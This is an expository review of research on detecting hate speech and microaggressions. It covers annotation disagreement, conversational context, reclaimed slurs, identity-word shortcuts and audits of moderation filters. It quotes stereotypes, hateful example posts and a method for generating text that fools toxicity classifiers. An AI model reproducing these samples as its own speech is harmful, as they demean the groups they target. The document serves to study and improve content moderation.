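The speaker can also cancel the inference by adding "and we won't have to, because plenty of women already meet them". A model trained on text where "lower our standards" often appears near "women" could flag the original sentence without drawing the inference, but it would then flag the longer version too, so the two sentences make a good minimal pair.

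### Slights as their targets remember them

Breitfeller and colleagues made the first computational study of microaggressions. They took their material from a Tumblr site where people fill in a form to describe a slight they have experienced, its context, and how it made them feel. The site had 2,934 submissions, including 1,314 about gender and 1,278 about race.

Researchers sorted 1,300 microaggressions into four overlapping themes. Some remarks attribute a stereotype to a person ("Girls just aren't good at math"), while others assign people a low position in society ("Oh, you work at an office? I bet you're a secretary"). In "teaming", the speaker claims to share the target's experience or plays it down, as in "It was just a joke! You're too sensitive." In "othering", the speaker treats a group as all alike or tells people that they don't really belong to it. Agreement between the three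 annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.46. A simple classifier reached an F1 of 0.58 for stereotypes but only 0.16 for othering, which was the rarest theme. The researchers ran seven example remarks through Perspective, a commercial filter, and none scored above 0.27 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

Every account on the site is a report of harm, so the researchers were studying harmful statements as the targets remembered them. They warn that people may misremember remarks, and that some kinds of remark are more memorable than others. For these reasons they consider the accounts unsuitable for training a classifier to find microaggressions. Another danger is that a filter trained on the accounts as examples of harm would learn to flag people who describe being slighted.

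*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) may make this mistake in its table of earlier datasets, which lists Breitfeller and colleagues' data as 2,934 posts from Reddit, 100% of them hateful. But 2,934 is the number of accounts of harm on the Tumblr site, so the table seems to count these reports as hate.

Breitfeller and colleagues searched Reddit for microaggressions that nobody had reported. They assumed that women and non-binary people would find such remarks more offensive than men did, and trained a classifier to predict that gap. A second classifier predicted offensiveness in general. Of 120 posts they picked using the two classifiers, 13 (10.8%) were microaggressions, compared with 6 of 200 random posts (3%). The predicted gap was no more useful than general offensiveness; 7 of the 13 were found using general offensiveness. One reason may be that men were sometimes the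 more offended group.

The remarks on Reddit also differed in kind. Stereotypes appeared in 53% of the gender-related reports but in only 3% of the Reddit cases. The 3% can't be exact, because one of the 19 Reddit cases is already 5%. Most of the Reddit cases objectified women, often in forums where men talk to other men. The targets of such remarks are rarely there to hear and report them.

### What BERT and GPT-2 missed

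ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and removed those with explicit abuse. Crowdworkers labelled about 19,000 of the rest and found 4,909 cases of implicit hate. BERT's best F1 for separating these from harmless tweets was 70.4. The best classifier based on word counts reached 64.4, and Perspective reached 55.2.

Three trained research assistants also sorted the hateful tweets into classes. BERT missed some classes far more often than others.

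| Class | Tweets at first | Tweets in the final set | Missed by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement, including praise of Nazism | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| White grievance | 1,455 | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | 241 | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | 134 | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats | 57 | 666 | 5.5% |

Irony is probably harder for BERT than these results suggest. The three classes that BERT missed least are the ones that the researchers enlarged because they had too few examples. They ran an earlier BERT classifier over unlabelled tweets, sampled those it assigned to these classes and had the assistants check them. They also added posts from other collections. A tweet that one BERT model has classified as ironic will probably be easy for the next, and ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge this risk. When they read 100 of the tweets that BERT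 had missed, 15 involved irony.

Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether each of 44,671 posts was offensive and, if it demeaned a group, write down the implied stereotype. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early generative model, to do the same. Its F1 for offensiveness was 78.8, but it often wrote stereotypes that had little to do with the post. In one joke, a Black pupil throws a paper ball at the trash and misses, and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The annotators inferred the stereotype that Black people are good at basketball, but GPT-2 wrote "black people are trash". According to Sap and colleagues, the model tended to be right when the post and the stereotype shared many words.

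In another of their examples, GPT-2 found no target, which they count as a failure to detect subtle bias. The writer of the post says that all-female casts bother him, but that he has never noticed the hundreds of films with no female characters. The annotators took this as saying that women can't act or play leading roles. The post reads much more like a parody of men who complain about all-female casts. If so, the writer is condemning sexism, and GPT-2's answer was better than the annotators'.

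For ToxiGen, Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half from hateful prompts and half from harmless ones. Only 1.8% contained swear words or slurs. To make some of them harder, they let a classifier interfere with the choice of each word. A candidate word's score was

$$0.5\,\log p_{\text{language model}} + 0.5\,\log p_{\text{classifier}}$$

where the second probability is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. Suppose GPT-3, writing from a hateful prompt, gives one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.2, and the classifier's probability of "harmless" is 0.2 with the first word and 0.8 with the second. The products are 0.10 and 0.16, so the second word wins and the sentence becomes more likely to fool the classifier.

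The researchers measured results by AUC, the chance that a random harmful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Training HateBERT on ToxiGen raised its AUC from 0.57 to 0.96 on the collection's own test, but only from 0.60 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred. Much of what it learned was evidently specific to GPT-3's sentences. (A HateBERT trained on ToxiGen is also the model that flagged more counterspeech than hate in Gligorić and colleagues' test.)

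The labels were another problem, because they were based on the prompt rather than on what GPT-3 wrote. People who checked a sample of the sentences labeled toxic agreed with the label for only 67.7% of those written without the classifier's interference and 40.3% of those written with it. The best training set contained equal numbers of both kinds, so readers would not consider perhaps half of its "toxic" examples toxic.

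### Results since 2025

Newer models have improved most on data they weren't trained on. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, compared several kinds of model, including embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Of these, E5 is related to RoBERTa, while NV-Embed and Jasper derive from larger generative models. The table gives macro-F1 after training on Latent Hatred's tweets. The ToxiGen test uses statements rated by people. The BERT and RoBERTa scores come from an earlier team that used an improved training method.

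| Model | Latent Hatred | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.6 | 62.9 |
| RoBERTa | 80.6 | 64.5 |
| E5 | 79.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 78.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 77.0 | 71.4 |
| Jasper | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed, frozen | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| NV-Embed, fine-tuned | 81.2 | 84.8 |

On Latent Hatred, all the models score within five points of each other, and BERT beats both generative models. On ToxiGen, the best embedding model scores more than 20 points higher than BERT. A platform's posts will always differ from the data its filter was trained on, so the second column better indicates how useful a filter would be.

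Larger generative models probably do better than the two in the table. According to *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), Jaremko and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 identified implicitly abusive language almost as well as humans.

Some models infer harm where there is none. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that generative models were so sensitive to certain groups and topics that they classified harmless statements as hate. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause in eleven models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo called the comment "Yes you are." toxic. About half of the harmless comments that GPT-4o flagged contained no offensive term. But only about one in six of all the harmless comments in the study's three datasets contained one. If the figure of one half holds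 for the three datasets combined, GPT-4o was about five times as likely to flag a harmless comment with an offensive term as one without. Larger models flagged fewer harmless comments than smaller ones from the same group.

The researchers also asked three of the models to imagine who had written each short comment, and in what situation. The models imagined debates, conspiracies and politics more often for comments they had wrongly flagged than for comments they had passed. These imagined scenes don't necessarily show why a model flagged a comment, so the researchers also put a topic before the comments, which changed how many the models flagged. A comment like "Yes you are." doesn't include its context, and these models seem to have assumed a hostile one too readily.

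In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) sort comments into three groups by what a reader needs to understand them. A small encoder handles comments whose meaning is plain. For comments that allude to a person or event, a generative model first writes an explanation, without being asked whether the comment is hateful, and an encoder then reads the comment and the explanation together. Their example is "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which they take as an allusion to enslaved people thrown overboard from ships. For sarcastic remarks like "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", a generative model infers the missing context. The team argues that background facts only distract a model from this kind of sarcasm. The system beat earlier ones on four datasets. But "brave" may be sincere, and a model that has to infer the context can wrongly infer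 hostility. The models that flagged "Yes you are." may have made this mistake.

### Whose judgement the label records

Whether a model flags too much depends on who decides which statements are harmless. In Gunturi and colleagues' workshop, the non-Black participants thought "Do Black people even tan?" was an innocent question, while the Black participants suspected a put-down disguised as curiosity. All six Black participants objected to both the figure about violent outbreaks and the post about natural athletes, but three of the nine non-Black participants read the figure as a plain statistic, and two saw nothing wrong with the post.

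Gunturi and colleagues call the non-Black participants' answers errors and attribute them to unfamiliarity with the stereotypes. That is plausible for the watermelon stereotype, which someone who has never seen the caricature wouldn't recognize. But nationality may matter as well as race. The non-Black participants were mostly South Asian or Middle Eastern students, and none were white Americans. Some may have grown up where the caricature is unknown. White Americans might know the stereotype and still disagree about whether the question is harmful.

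A majority vote can erase such a difference. Suppose that only Black annotators recognise a certain slight, that they make up a share p of the pool, and that three annotators chosen at random vote on each post. The chance that the post gets the label "harmful" is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

In the workshop, p was 0.4, which gives 35%. Of Sap and colleagues' crowdworkers, 82% were white and 4% were Black, so p is 0.04 and the chance is about 0.5%. This is an extreme case, since many white people recognise slights against Black people. Sap and colleagues also asked whether a post could be offensive to anyone, which encourages annotators to think beyond their own reaction.

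A model trained on majority votes learns to predict what most people in that pool would say. If most of them consider the question about tanning harmless, a model that predicts their votes perfectly will label it harmless, and more data from the same pool won't change that. If a model agreed with the Black participants instead, its answer would count as a false positive under those labels. Some of GPT-4o's apparent false positives may have arisen this way, because some of the comments it judged came from Sap and colleagues' dataset.

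Soft labels, as in EXIST, would preserve the minority's view as a share of the votes, but that share still depends on who the annotators are. Gunturi and colleagues instead let the Black participants' labels settle disagreements. That makes sense when the question is whether a remark demeans Black people, although six students can't speak for everyone, and the people targeted sometimes disagree.

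Replacing the annotators with a language model would make the labels more consistent, but not neutral. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models on 39 annotation tasks. Eighteen rated texts containing names associated with Black people as more aggressive. With Asian names, 17 rated the people in the texts as more intelligent, and 18 rated them as less confident. A filter trained on such labels would learn both hostile and flattering stereotypes.

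### Three reasons for failure

When a model does not flag a post like the one about watermelon, it may lack the necessary background information, it may have the information but not use it, or the post's label may be in dispute. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

**Missing knowledge.** Coded symbols such as #WPWW ("white pride world wide") appeared in 15 of the 100 missed tweets that ElSherief and colleagues read. Cheremetiev and colleagues attribute some of NV-Embed's misses to missing background knowledge. One such tweet makes sense only to people who know what the alt-right is. Adding knowledge has hardly helped so far, which suggests that missing knowledge may not be the main problem. When ElSherief and colleagues gave BERT extra vectors for people, groups and things named in the tweets, its F1 fell from 70.4 to 69.9 with one source and to 69.3 with another. Cheremetiev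 and colleagues had Llama 2 write background notes for a BERT model trained on tweets, which raised macro-F1 from 77.1 to 77.3. These attempts may have supplied the wrong knowledge, however, since a vector for "white people" is unlikely to help a model decode #WPWW.

**Unused knowledge.** The best evidence that a model can have knowledge it doesn't use is in the two NV-Embed rows of the table. When Cheremetiev and colleagues froze the model and trained only a small classifier on its vectors, it scored 76.6 on ToxiGen. Fine-tuning the model itself on the same tweets raised the score to 84.8. The roughly 11,000 tweets came from groups hostile to particular races, religions, immigrants and gay people, so they can't have taught the model much about stereotypes of people with physical disabilities, for example, which ToxiGen also covers. The model probably learned these stereotypes in its earlier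 training, and fine-tuning made it use them. But there are no scores for individual groups, so the gain could have come mostly from groups that the tweets did cover.

**Disputed labels.** All three crowdworkers agreed on only 45.6% of Latent Hatred's tweets. Cheremetiev and colleagues found tweets labelled harmless that look plainly hateful, including one about who is "behind" the idea of white guilt that is "ravaging" Western societies. Doubtful labels would explain why very different models all score about 80 on this dataset, and why NV-Embed did better on ToxiGen, which it had never trained on, than on new tweets from its own training collection. NV-Embed may also have done better on ToxiGen because ToxiGen's statements are easier to understand than tweets taken out of their conversations.

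A tester could often tell the three apart by asking a generative model separate questions about the same post. For "Why do Black people like watermelon?", the tester would first ask whether there is a stereotype about Black people and watermelon. If the model can't describe one, it lacks the information. If it describes the stereotype correctly but still doesn't flag the post, it isn't using that information, and a prompt that tells it to consider stereotypes first might be enough. The tester should then show the post to people who know the stereotype. If they disagree about whether the question is harmful, any answer the model gives will be wrong according to some of them.

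## The conversation and the speaker's identity

A reader who knows the stereotype can work out what "Why do Black people like watermelon?" implies. General knowledge doesn't help with the reply "Finally, someone said it", because its meaning depends on the post it answers, called the parent post:

- After "Valley people are thieves, all of them", the reply endorses a harmful statement.
- After "People here call us thieves every day and the moderators do nothing", it supports the targets.

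If a filter receives only the reply, a model of any size produces the same vectors in both cases and so the same label, which is wrong in one of them.

Where a statement is posted can also affect whether it is harmful or a report of harm. In a thread where shop workers list what customers have said to them, a post containing only "You people are vermin" is a report of harm. The meaning of some slurs also depends on who uses them, because the people they target have adopted them.

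The usual remedy is to give the model the parent and the reply together, with a separator token between them, so that self-attention can draw on both.

### How often the parent changes the label

Three teams had people label the same posts with and without the preceding conversation. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) used tweets, and *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) used Reddit comments.

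| Site | Posts labelled both ways | Context shown | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 250 | Parent and discussion title | 5.2% |
| Twitter | 8,018 | All earlier tweets still online | At least 8.4% |
| Reddit | 6,846 | Parent | 38.3% |

The Reddit annotators chose between hate, counter-hate and neutral, and seeing the parent comment mattered most for counter-hate. Of the comments labelled counter-hate by annotators who saw the parent, only 26.2% got the same label from annotators who saw the comment alone, who labelled 55.1% neutral and 18.7% hate. (The paper's text gives these percentages in the opposite direction, but they add up to 100% only this way.) "You're a sick person" looked like hate until annotators saw that it answered a jibe about incest pornography. "A brick is more effective" looked neutral until they saw that the parent recommended hitting a woman in the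 face with a chair.

Much of the gap between 5% and 38% comes from how the studies chose their posts and labels. Pavlopoulos and colleagues picked comments at random, and nearly all were harmless. Yu and colleagues searched for hate words and kept pairs in which the parent or the reply contained one. They also defined counter-hate by reference to hate in another comment, so annotators can hardly identify it without seeing that comment. If we merge counter-hate with neutral, the share of labels that change falls to about 21%.

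Context had opposite overall effects in the other two studies. It raised the number of Wikipedia comments that looked toxic from 11 to 16, but cut the number of tweets that looked abusive from 1,472 to 800. This is partly because 239 of the 250 Wikipedia comments looked harmless without context, which left far more room for an increase. Of the 11 that looked toxic, 4 (36%) became harmless in context, compared with at least 46% of the tweets that had looked abusive. Eleven comments is a very small sample, but in both studies, posts that looked bad by themselves often looked harmless in context.

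Friends also swear at each other on Twitter more than editors do on Wikipedia. In one of Menini and colleagues' examples, a user rehearses a furious phone call to someone who ignored an email, and a friend plays along by swearing and pretending to hang up. The correlation between swear words and the label "abusive" was 0.77 when annotators saw tweets without context and 0.39 when they saw the context. The sample probably contains a larger share of this banter than Twitter originally did, because the tweets came from an older dataset and the missing ones presumably included the worst abuse. Only 38% of that dataset's abusive tweets were still online, compared with 55% of the others.

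Annotators who saw the context called 12% of tweets that followed one earlier tweet abusive, and 6% of those that followed more than five. Without context, the figures were 20% and 14%, so the drop reflects milder tweets in long threads rather than the extra context.

None of the three teams had people label the posts twice under the same conditions. Some of the changes in labels are therefore due to ordinary disagreement between annotators, but it's impossible to say how many.

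### Whether classifiers gain from the parent

For their second experiment, Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected labels for 20,000 more Wikipedia comments, and the labelers saw the parent comment for half of them. BERT trained on that half had an AUC of 0.735 with or without the parent comment. Perspective's AUC rose from 0.793 to 0.819 when the researchers pasted the parent in front of the comment, but the increase could be due to chance. They found no evidence that context helps the classifiers.

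The experiment was unlikely to find any benefit from context because only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, which left about 90 for training and 30 for each test. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), by the same group, looked separately at posts that people rated differently when shown the parent comment. On those posts, Perspective's error was clearly smaller when it received the parent comment.

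Menini and colleagues found that BERT's macro-F1 was 0.893 on labels that annotators gave without seeing the earlier tweets in the conversation. It was at best 0.766 when annotators had seen those tweets, even though BERT received them too. The gap remained when both datasets had the same number of abusive tweets. Menini and colleagues conclude that the high scores on standard datasets may be too optimistic. This seems right, since swear words alone predict the first set of labels fairly well. But the researchers didn't test any model on the second set using only the tweet being labelled, so the experiment doesn't show whether the earlier tweets helped. Adding more earlier tweets made no difference, perhaps because they cut BERT's input off at 256 tokens, which is too few for a long thread.

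Yu and colleagues tested models with and without the parent comment. RoBERTa's average F1 was 0.58 with the comment alone and 0.61 with the parent, and its F1 for counter-hate rose from 0.38 to 0.44. They describe the improvement as significant, but their significance tests compare models that had both the parent and extra training data with a model that had neither. With the extra data, average F1 was 0.61 without the parent and 0.64 with it. The three-point gain in both comparisons is probably real, but it is small for a task in which seeing the parent changed more than a third of people's labels. The parent can also cause errors. After an abusive comment about a woman, the best model classified "I have lost all respect for her" as hate, while the annotators considered it neutral.

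*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) also lists earlier studies with mixed results. Adding titles or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points in some studies, but in others context had no effect or made the model worse.

The newest experiment found almost no gain from including the parent comment. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, fine-tuned encoders on English and Danish comments. Their best model had an average F1 of 82% with the parent comment and 81.6% without it. So small a difference is odd, because one of the three things the model had to predict was whether the reply agrees with the parent. Many replies may show this by their wording ("exactly", "nonsense"), or the average may hide a larger gain on one of the labels.

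Dencker and colleagues still used only one parent post. Encoders such as ModernBERT could read a whole thread, but a published test of whether that helps them recognise harmful speech is hard to find. Labels for such a test would also be hard to collect. In a pilot study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, annotators who were shown more of the conversation tended to ignore all of it.

### Reclaimed slurs

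A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship, as many people now do with "queer". In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested whether filters recognise this use. They took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with eight slurs in turn. Six gender-queer annotators shared the work of judging the sentences, first assuming that the author belonged to the slur's target group and then assuming that the author didn't.

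Annotators judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful if a member of the group wrote them and 82.4% if an outsider did. So for about two thirds of the sentences, the right label depends on the author, and a filter given only the text must be wrong about either the member or the outsider. Some of this gap comes from the annotators' instructions, because nine of the eleven criteria for harm, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, applied only to outsiders.

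Judgments about reports of harm depended less on who was speaking. The annotators never judged it harmful when a member of the targeted group recalled someone using a slur. They were also more lenient towards outsiders who recalled or quoted a slur than towards outsiders who used one in most other ways. A sentence like "a man on the street called me a [slur]" already contains the information a filter needs to attribute the slur to someone other than the speaker.

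Dorn and colleagues then asked three generative models to rate the sentences. One prompt gave only the definition of harm. Another added that the sentence's author was a member of the group, and a third also included four worked examples with reasoning. The table shows results for sentences written by group members.

| Model | Precision, definition only | Precision, identity and examples | Recall, definition only | Recall, identity and examples |
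|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

With the definition alone, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had hardly better precision than the 0.16 or so that flagging every sentence would give. Stating the author's identity without examples raised GPT-3.5's F1 from about 0.30 to 0.39 and barely changed the others. The models would probably make fewer errors on ordinary posts, because the researchers chose tweets that another filter, Detoxify, rated as highly toxic.

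The paper claims that models do worst when the text makes clear that the author is a member, for example by saying "us". The best F1 on these 464 sentences was 0.24. But the published recalls are all multiples of one fifteenth, so apparently only 15 of the sentences were harmful, and F1 is nearly always low for such a rare class. The precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless sentences in this set, compared with roughly 80% of the harmless sentences by members in general. That is still a terrible error rate, but it is lower than the rate for members in general, which contradicts the claim. The models may have made some use of words like "us", or these sentences may have been milder.

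*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, LGBTQ people and women. Annotators from each group said whether they would report a post if its author were a member of the group, and if the author were an outsider. Perspective gives a post the same score in both cases. The average gap between its score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.30 for members and 0.22 for outsiders. For the slur against Black people, the gaps were 0.42 and 0.14, so Perspective in effect scored posts by Black writers as if outsiders had written them. The slur against women was an exception, as the scores matched the annotators' judgments slightly better for members.

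The annotators often disagreed about whether a slur was reclaimed. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.10 for the one against LGBTQ people and −0.03 for the one against Black people. They had only the text of the posts, and some couldn't imagine certain posts as reclaimed uses.

A later audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), used the same posts to test eight generative systems, including GPT-4o and several built for moderation, against the annotators' majority vote. Agreement (kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for posts with the slur against Black people. Chance and Chang suggest that these systems have the most trouble understanding Black users' language. That may be true, but the annotators agreed with one another no better than chance on those posts, so even an excellent model would have had trouble matching their majority.

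The plain prompt also didn't tell the models to assume, as the annotators had, that the author was a member. A second prompt added this instruction and definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It improved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 worse, and because it made both changes at once, their separate effects are unknown. For ShieldGemma, a moderation model, the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts. These are all older models, and the results may not hold for current ones.

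### Telling a filter who is speaking

The annotators' judgments are a reason to give a filter the author's identity. Without that information, a platform must either remove posts that members of the group consider harmless or leave up the same words from people who mean them as abuse. Human readers look at the author's profile, and a filter could use it too.

The organisers of a 2026 competition tried this with LGBTQ slurs. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, published 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English, and let teams use the authors' biographies for the first two languages. One team, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had a generative model guess from each tweet and biography whether the author was affiliated with the LGBTQ community. They trained an encoder to predict these guesses and mixed its vector with that of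 an ordinary text encoder:

$$h = g \odot h_{\text{text}} + (1-g) \odot h_{\text{user}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The model learns to compute g, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry. Where g is 0.7, the mixture adds 70% of the text encoder's entry to 30% of the user encoder's entry.

With the guess about the author, macro-F1 was 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, while a single encoder scored 0.90 and 0.67. The differences could be due to chance. There was little reason to expect the guess to help, because the single encoder also received the biography, and a guess based on the tweet and biography adds no information about the author. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a filter could work with reliable information about who is speaking.

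To take a speaker's identity into account, a platform would first have to ask users for their sexuality, gender identity and race, or infer them. Dorn and colleagues point out that publicly classifying people as trans can harm those who conceal it for their safety. Even if the platform kept its records secret, others could work out what they contain by noticing that a slur stays up on one account and comes down on another.

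People can also lie about their identity. A harasser who learns that the filter is lenient towards gay users can easily add a rainbow flag to his profile. The platform could demand proof, but that would make the privacy problem much worse.

The third objection is that the filter would stereotype people. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge this risk and use their guesses about affiliation only for training. The error could be large. The generative model classified 430 of the 1,086 Italian authors as affiliated, but only 207 of the tweets contained a reclaimed slur, so at least 223 of the 430, more than half, were not using one. A filter that took affiliation as permission would misread all of them. Some members of a group use slurs to attack each other, and in Dorn and colleagues' data this was the main reason that annotators judged a member's post harmful.

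Chance and Chang suggest sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers. This helps only if the reviewers can see the profile and the conversation, because people who see only the text disagree with one another, as the annotators did. The person a slur is addressed to usually knows the speaker better than any reviewer does, so a platform could leave a doubtful slur up unless that person objects. This would work fairly well between friends, but it wouldn't help people who are insulted in conversations they can't see.

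## Identity words, topic and data source as shortcuts

A filter can react to words that name a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", even if it has no information about the writer. Abusive posts often contain these words, so a model makes fewer errors in training if it treats them as signs of harm. People targeted by abuse use them too, since it's hard to explain a homophobic insult without saying that one is gay. An identity word then acts as a shortcut, because it predicts the label in one dataset but doesn't itself make a post harmful. A topic, a forum or one author's style can also act as a shortcut.

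### How one word raises a score

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe an early toxicity filter that gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, 100,000 comments would divide like this:

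| | Toxic | Harmless | Total | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "gay" | 288 | 212 | 500 | 57.6% |
| Without "gay" | 9,312 | 90,188 | 99,500 | 9.4% |
| All comments | 9,600 | 90,400 | 100,000 | 9.6% |

A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence could misjudge the harmless report "A man at the bus stop shouted at me for being gay". Suppose that, without the word "gay", the report would get a 0.10 probability of harm.

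1. A probability of 0.10 means odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.11.
2. "Gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.23% of the harmless ones, so it multiplies the odds by about 12.8.
3. The new odds are 1.42, which is a probability of 0.59.

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 now flags the report because of one word.

BERT can learn that "gay" matters in some contexts and not in others, but only if the fine-tuning data has enough harmless comments containing the word. By the same arithmetic, the Wikipedia data had about 270 such comments, and probably very few of them were reports of abuse. Dixon and colleagues' network could also use context, and they attribute its errors to the shortage of harmless examples. Not every identity word is a problem. "Atheist" appeared in 0.09% of toxic comments and 0.10% of all comments, so it didn't help predict toxicity.

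### Where shortcuts come from

Abuse is rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample of 10,000 might contain only ten examples. Researchers therefore search for keywords or choose pages where they expect abuse, and the resulting data reflects these choices.

Wiegand and colleagues found the clearest traces in a much-used dataset of 16,165 tweets by Waseem and Hovy, who had collected them by keyword. Many of the tweets were about whether women should commentate on football. To find suspicious words, Wiegand and colleagues ranked them by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more common abuse is among posts with a word w than among posts in general:

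$$\mathrm{PMI}(w) = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{abusive} \mid w)}{P(\text{abusive})}$$

For "gay" in the table above, this is log₂(57.6/9.6), or about 2.6. In a dataset close to a random sample of Twitter, the top ten words were all swear words, slurs and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". A classifier trained on that dataset labelled 70% of 500 other tweets about football or sport as abusive, although at most 5% were abusive.

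Choosing which pages to collect posts from can create shortcuts too. In a Facebook dataset whose creators picked pages on contentious topics, common Arabic names such as Azan and Nahid predicted abuse. Classifiers can also use a tweet's author as a shortcut. In Waseem and Hovy's data, two people wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one wrote 99% of the racist ones. A random split puts tweets by the same person in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by recognising that person's habits.

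Reports of harm are usually a rare class, which makes these problems worse because a few searches, forums or authors may supply most of the examples. Gunturi and colleagues, for example, found their acts and recalls with different search phrases and mostly in different forums. A model that relies on such differences can classify reports correctly in the test but later mistake a report of an insult for abuse because it appears in a forum where the training data had only abuse.

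### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A classifier that relies on the word "football" should do badly on data from other sources. Wiegand and colleagues checked this by reducing all the labels in six datasets to abusive or not abusive, then training a classifier on each dataset and testing it on the others. The table shows macro-F1, in percent, for three of the datasets. The Wikipedia and "broad Twitter" datasets began as random samples, to which their creators added more abuse.

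| Trained on | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on broad Twitter | Tested on Waseem and Hovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 88.2 | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Broad Twitter | 84.7 | 87.3 | 64.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 80.5 |

The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets lost about 20 points on the other two datasets, so much of its 80.5 came from patterns peculiar to its own data. (The classifier was FastText, a simple program much weaker than BERT, so an encoder's scores would differ.)

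The first two datasets look much better, but they may share a shortcut. About 76% of the abusive posts in each contain a word from a list of abusive words. A classifier that had learned little more than a list of swear words would do well on both, but it would also flag a woman's post repeating what a man shouted at her. So a good score on a second dataset only helps rule out shortcuts that the two datasets don't share. Identity words are a common shared shortcut, since people attack the same groups on most platforms.

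A bad score is also hard to interpret. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trains classifiers on each of 14 languages and tests them on the rest. It lists differences in dataset size, label definitions and post dates among the possible reasons for failure.

A generative model may already have seen the second dataset in training. When Sen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label several sexism and hate speech datasets in 2023, it did well on the older ones but poorly on one published after its launch. They suspect that the older datasets were in its training data.

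### Identity words in commercial filters

Two audits from 2025 tested whether identity words still affect the filters that companies sell. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran over half a million texts through five systems. They defined suppression as

$$\text{suppression of group } i = \frac{\text{false positive rate for texts about group } i}{\text{false positive rate for all texts}}$$

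If a filter flags 20% of all harmless texts and 44% of the harmless texts about Muslims, its suppression for Muslims is 44/20, or 2.2. For filters that return a score instead of a decision, suppression is the ratio of the median scores. On comments and social media posts, suppression for the worst-treated group was between 1.2 and 3.3, depending on the filter. Posts about non-Christian religions had high suppression in nearly all of the filters.

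These ratios don't show that the identity words caused the errors, because posts about Muslims may also contain more arguments about terrorism or more accounts of abuse. The labels are also doubtful. When the researchers read 50 texts from this material that were labelled harmless but flagged by OpenAI's filter, they found biased speech against a group in 23. Some of these may have been quotations or reports, which the researchers didn't count separately, but others may have been hateful posts with the wrong label.

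One of their datasets avoids most of these problems. It consists of short templates such as "hug gay" and "hug male", in which only the identity word changes. These are the suppression values for that dataset:

| Identity words | Perspective | OpenAI's filter | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT | 3.60 | 3.59 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Straight | 2.28 | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Disability | 2.92 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
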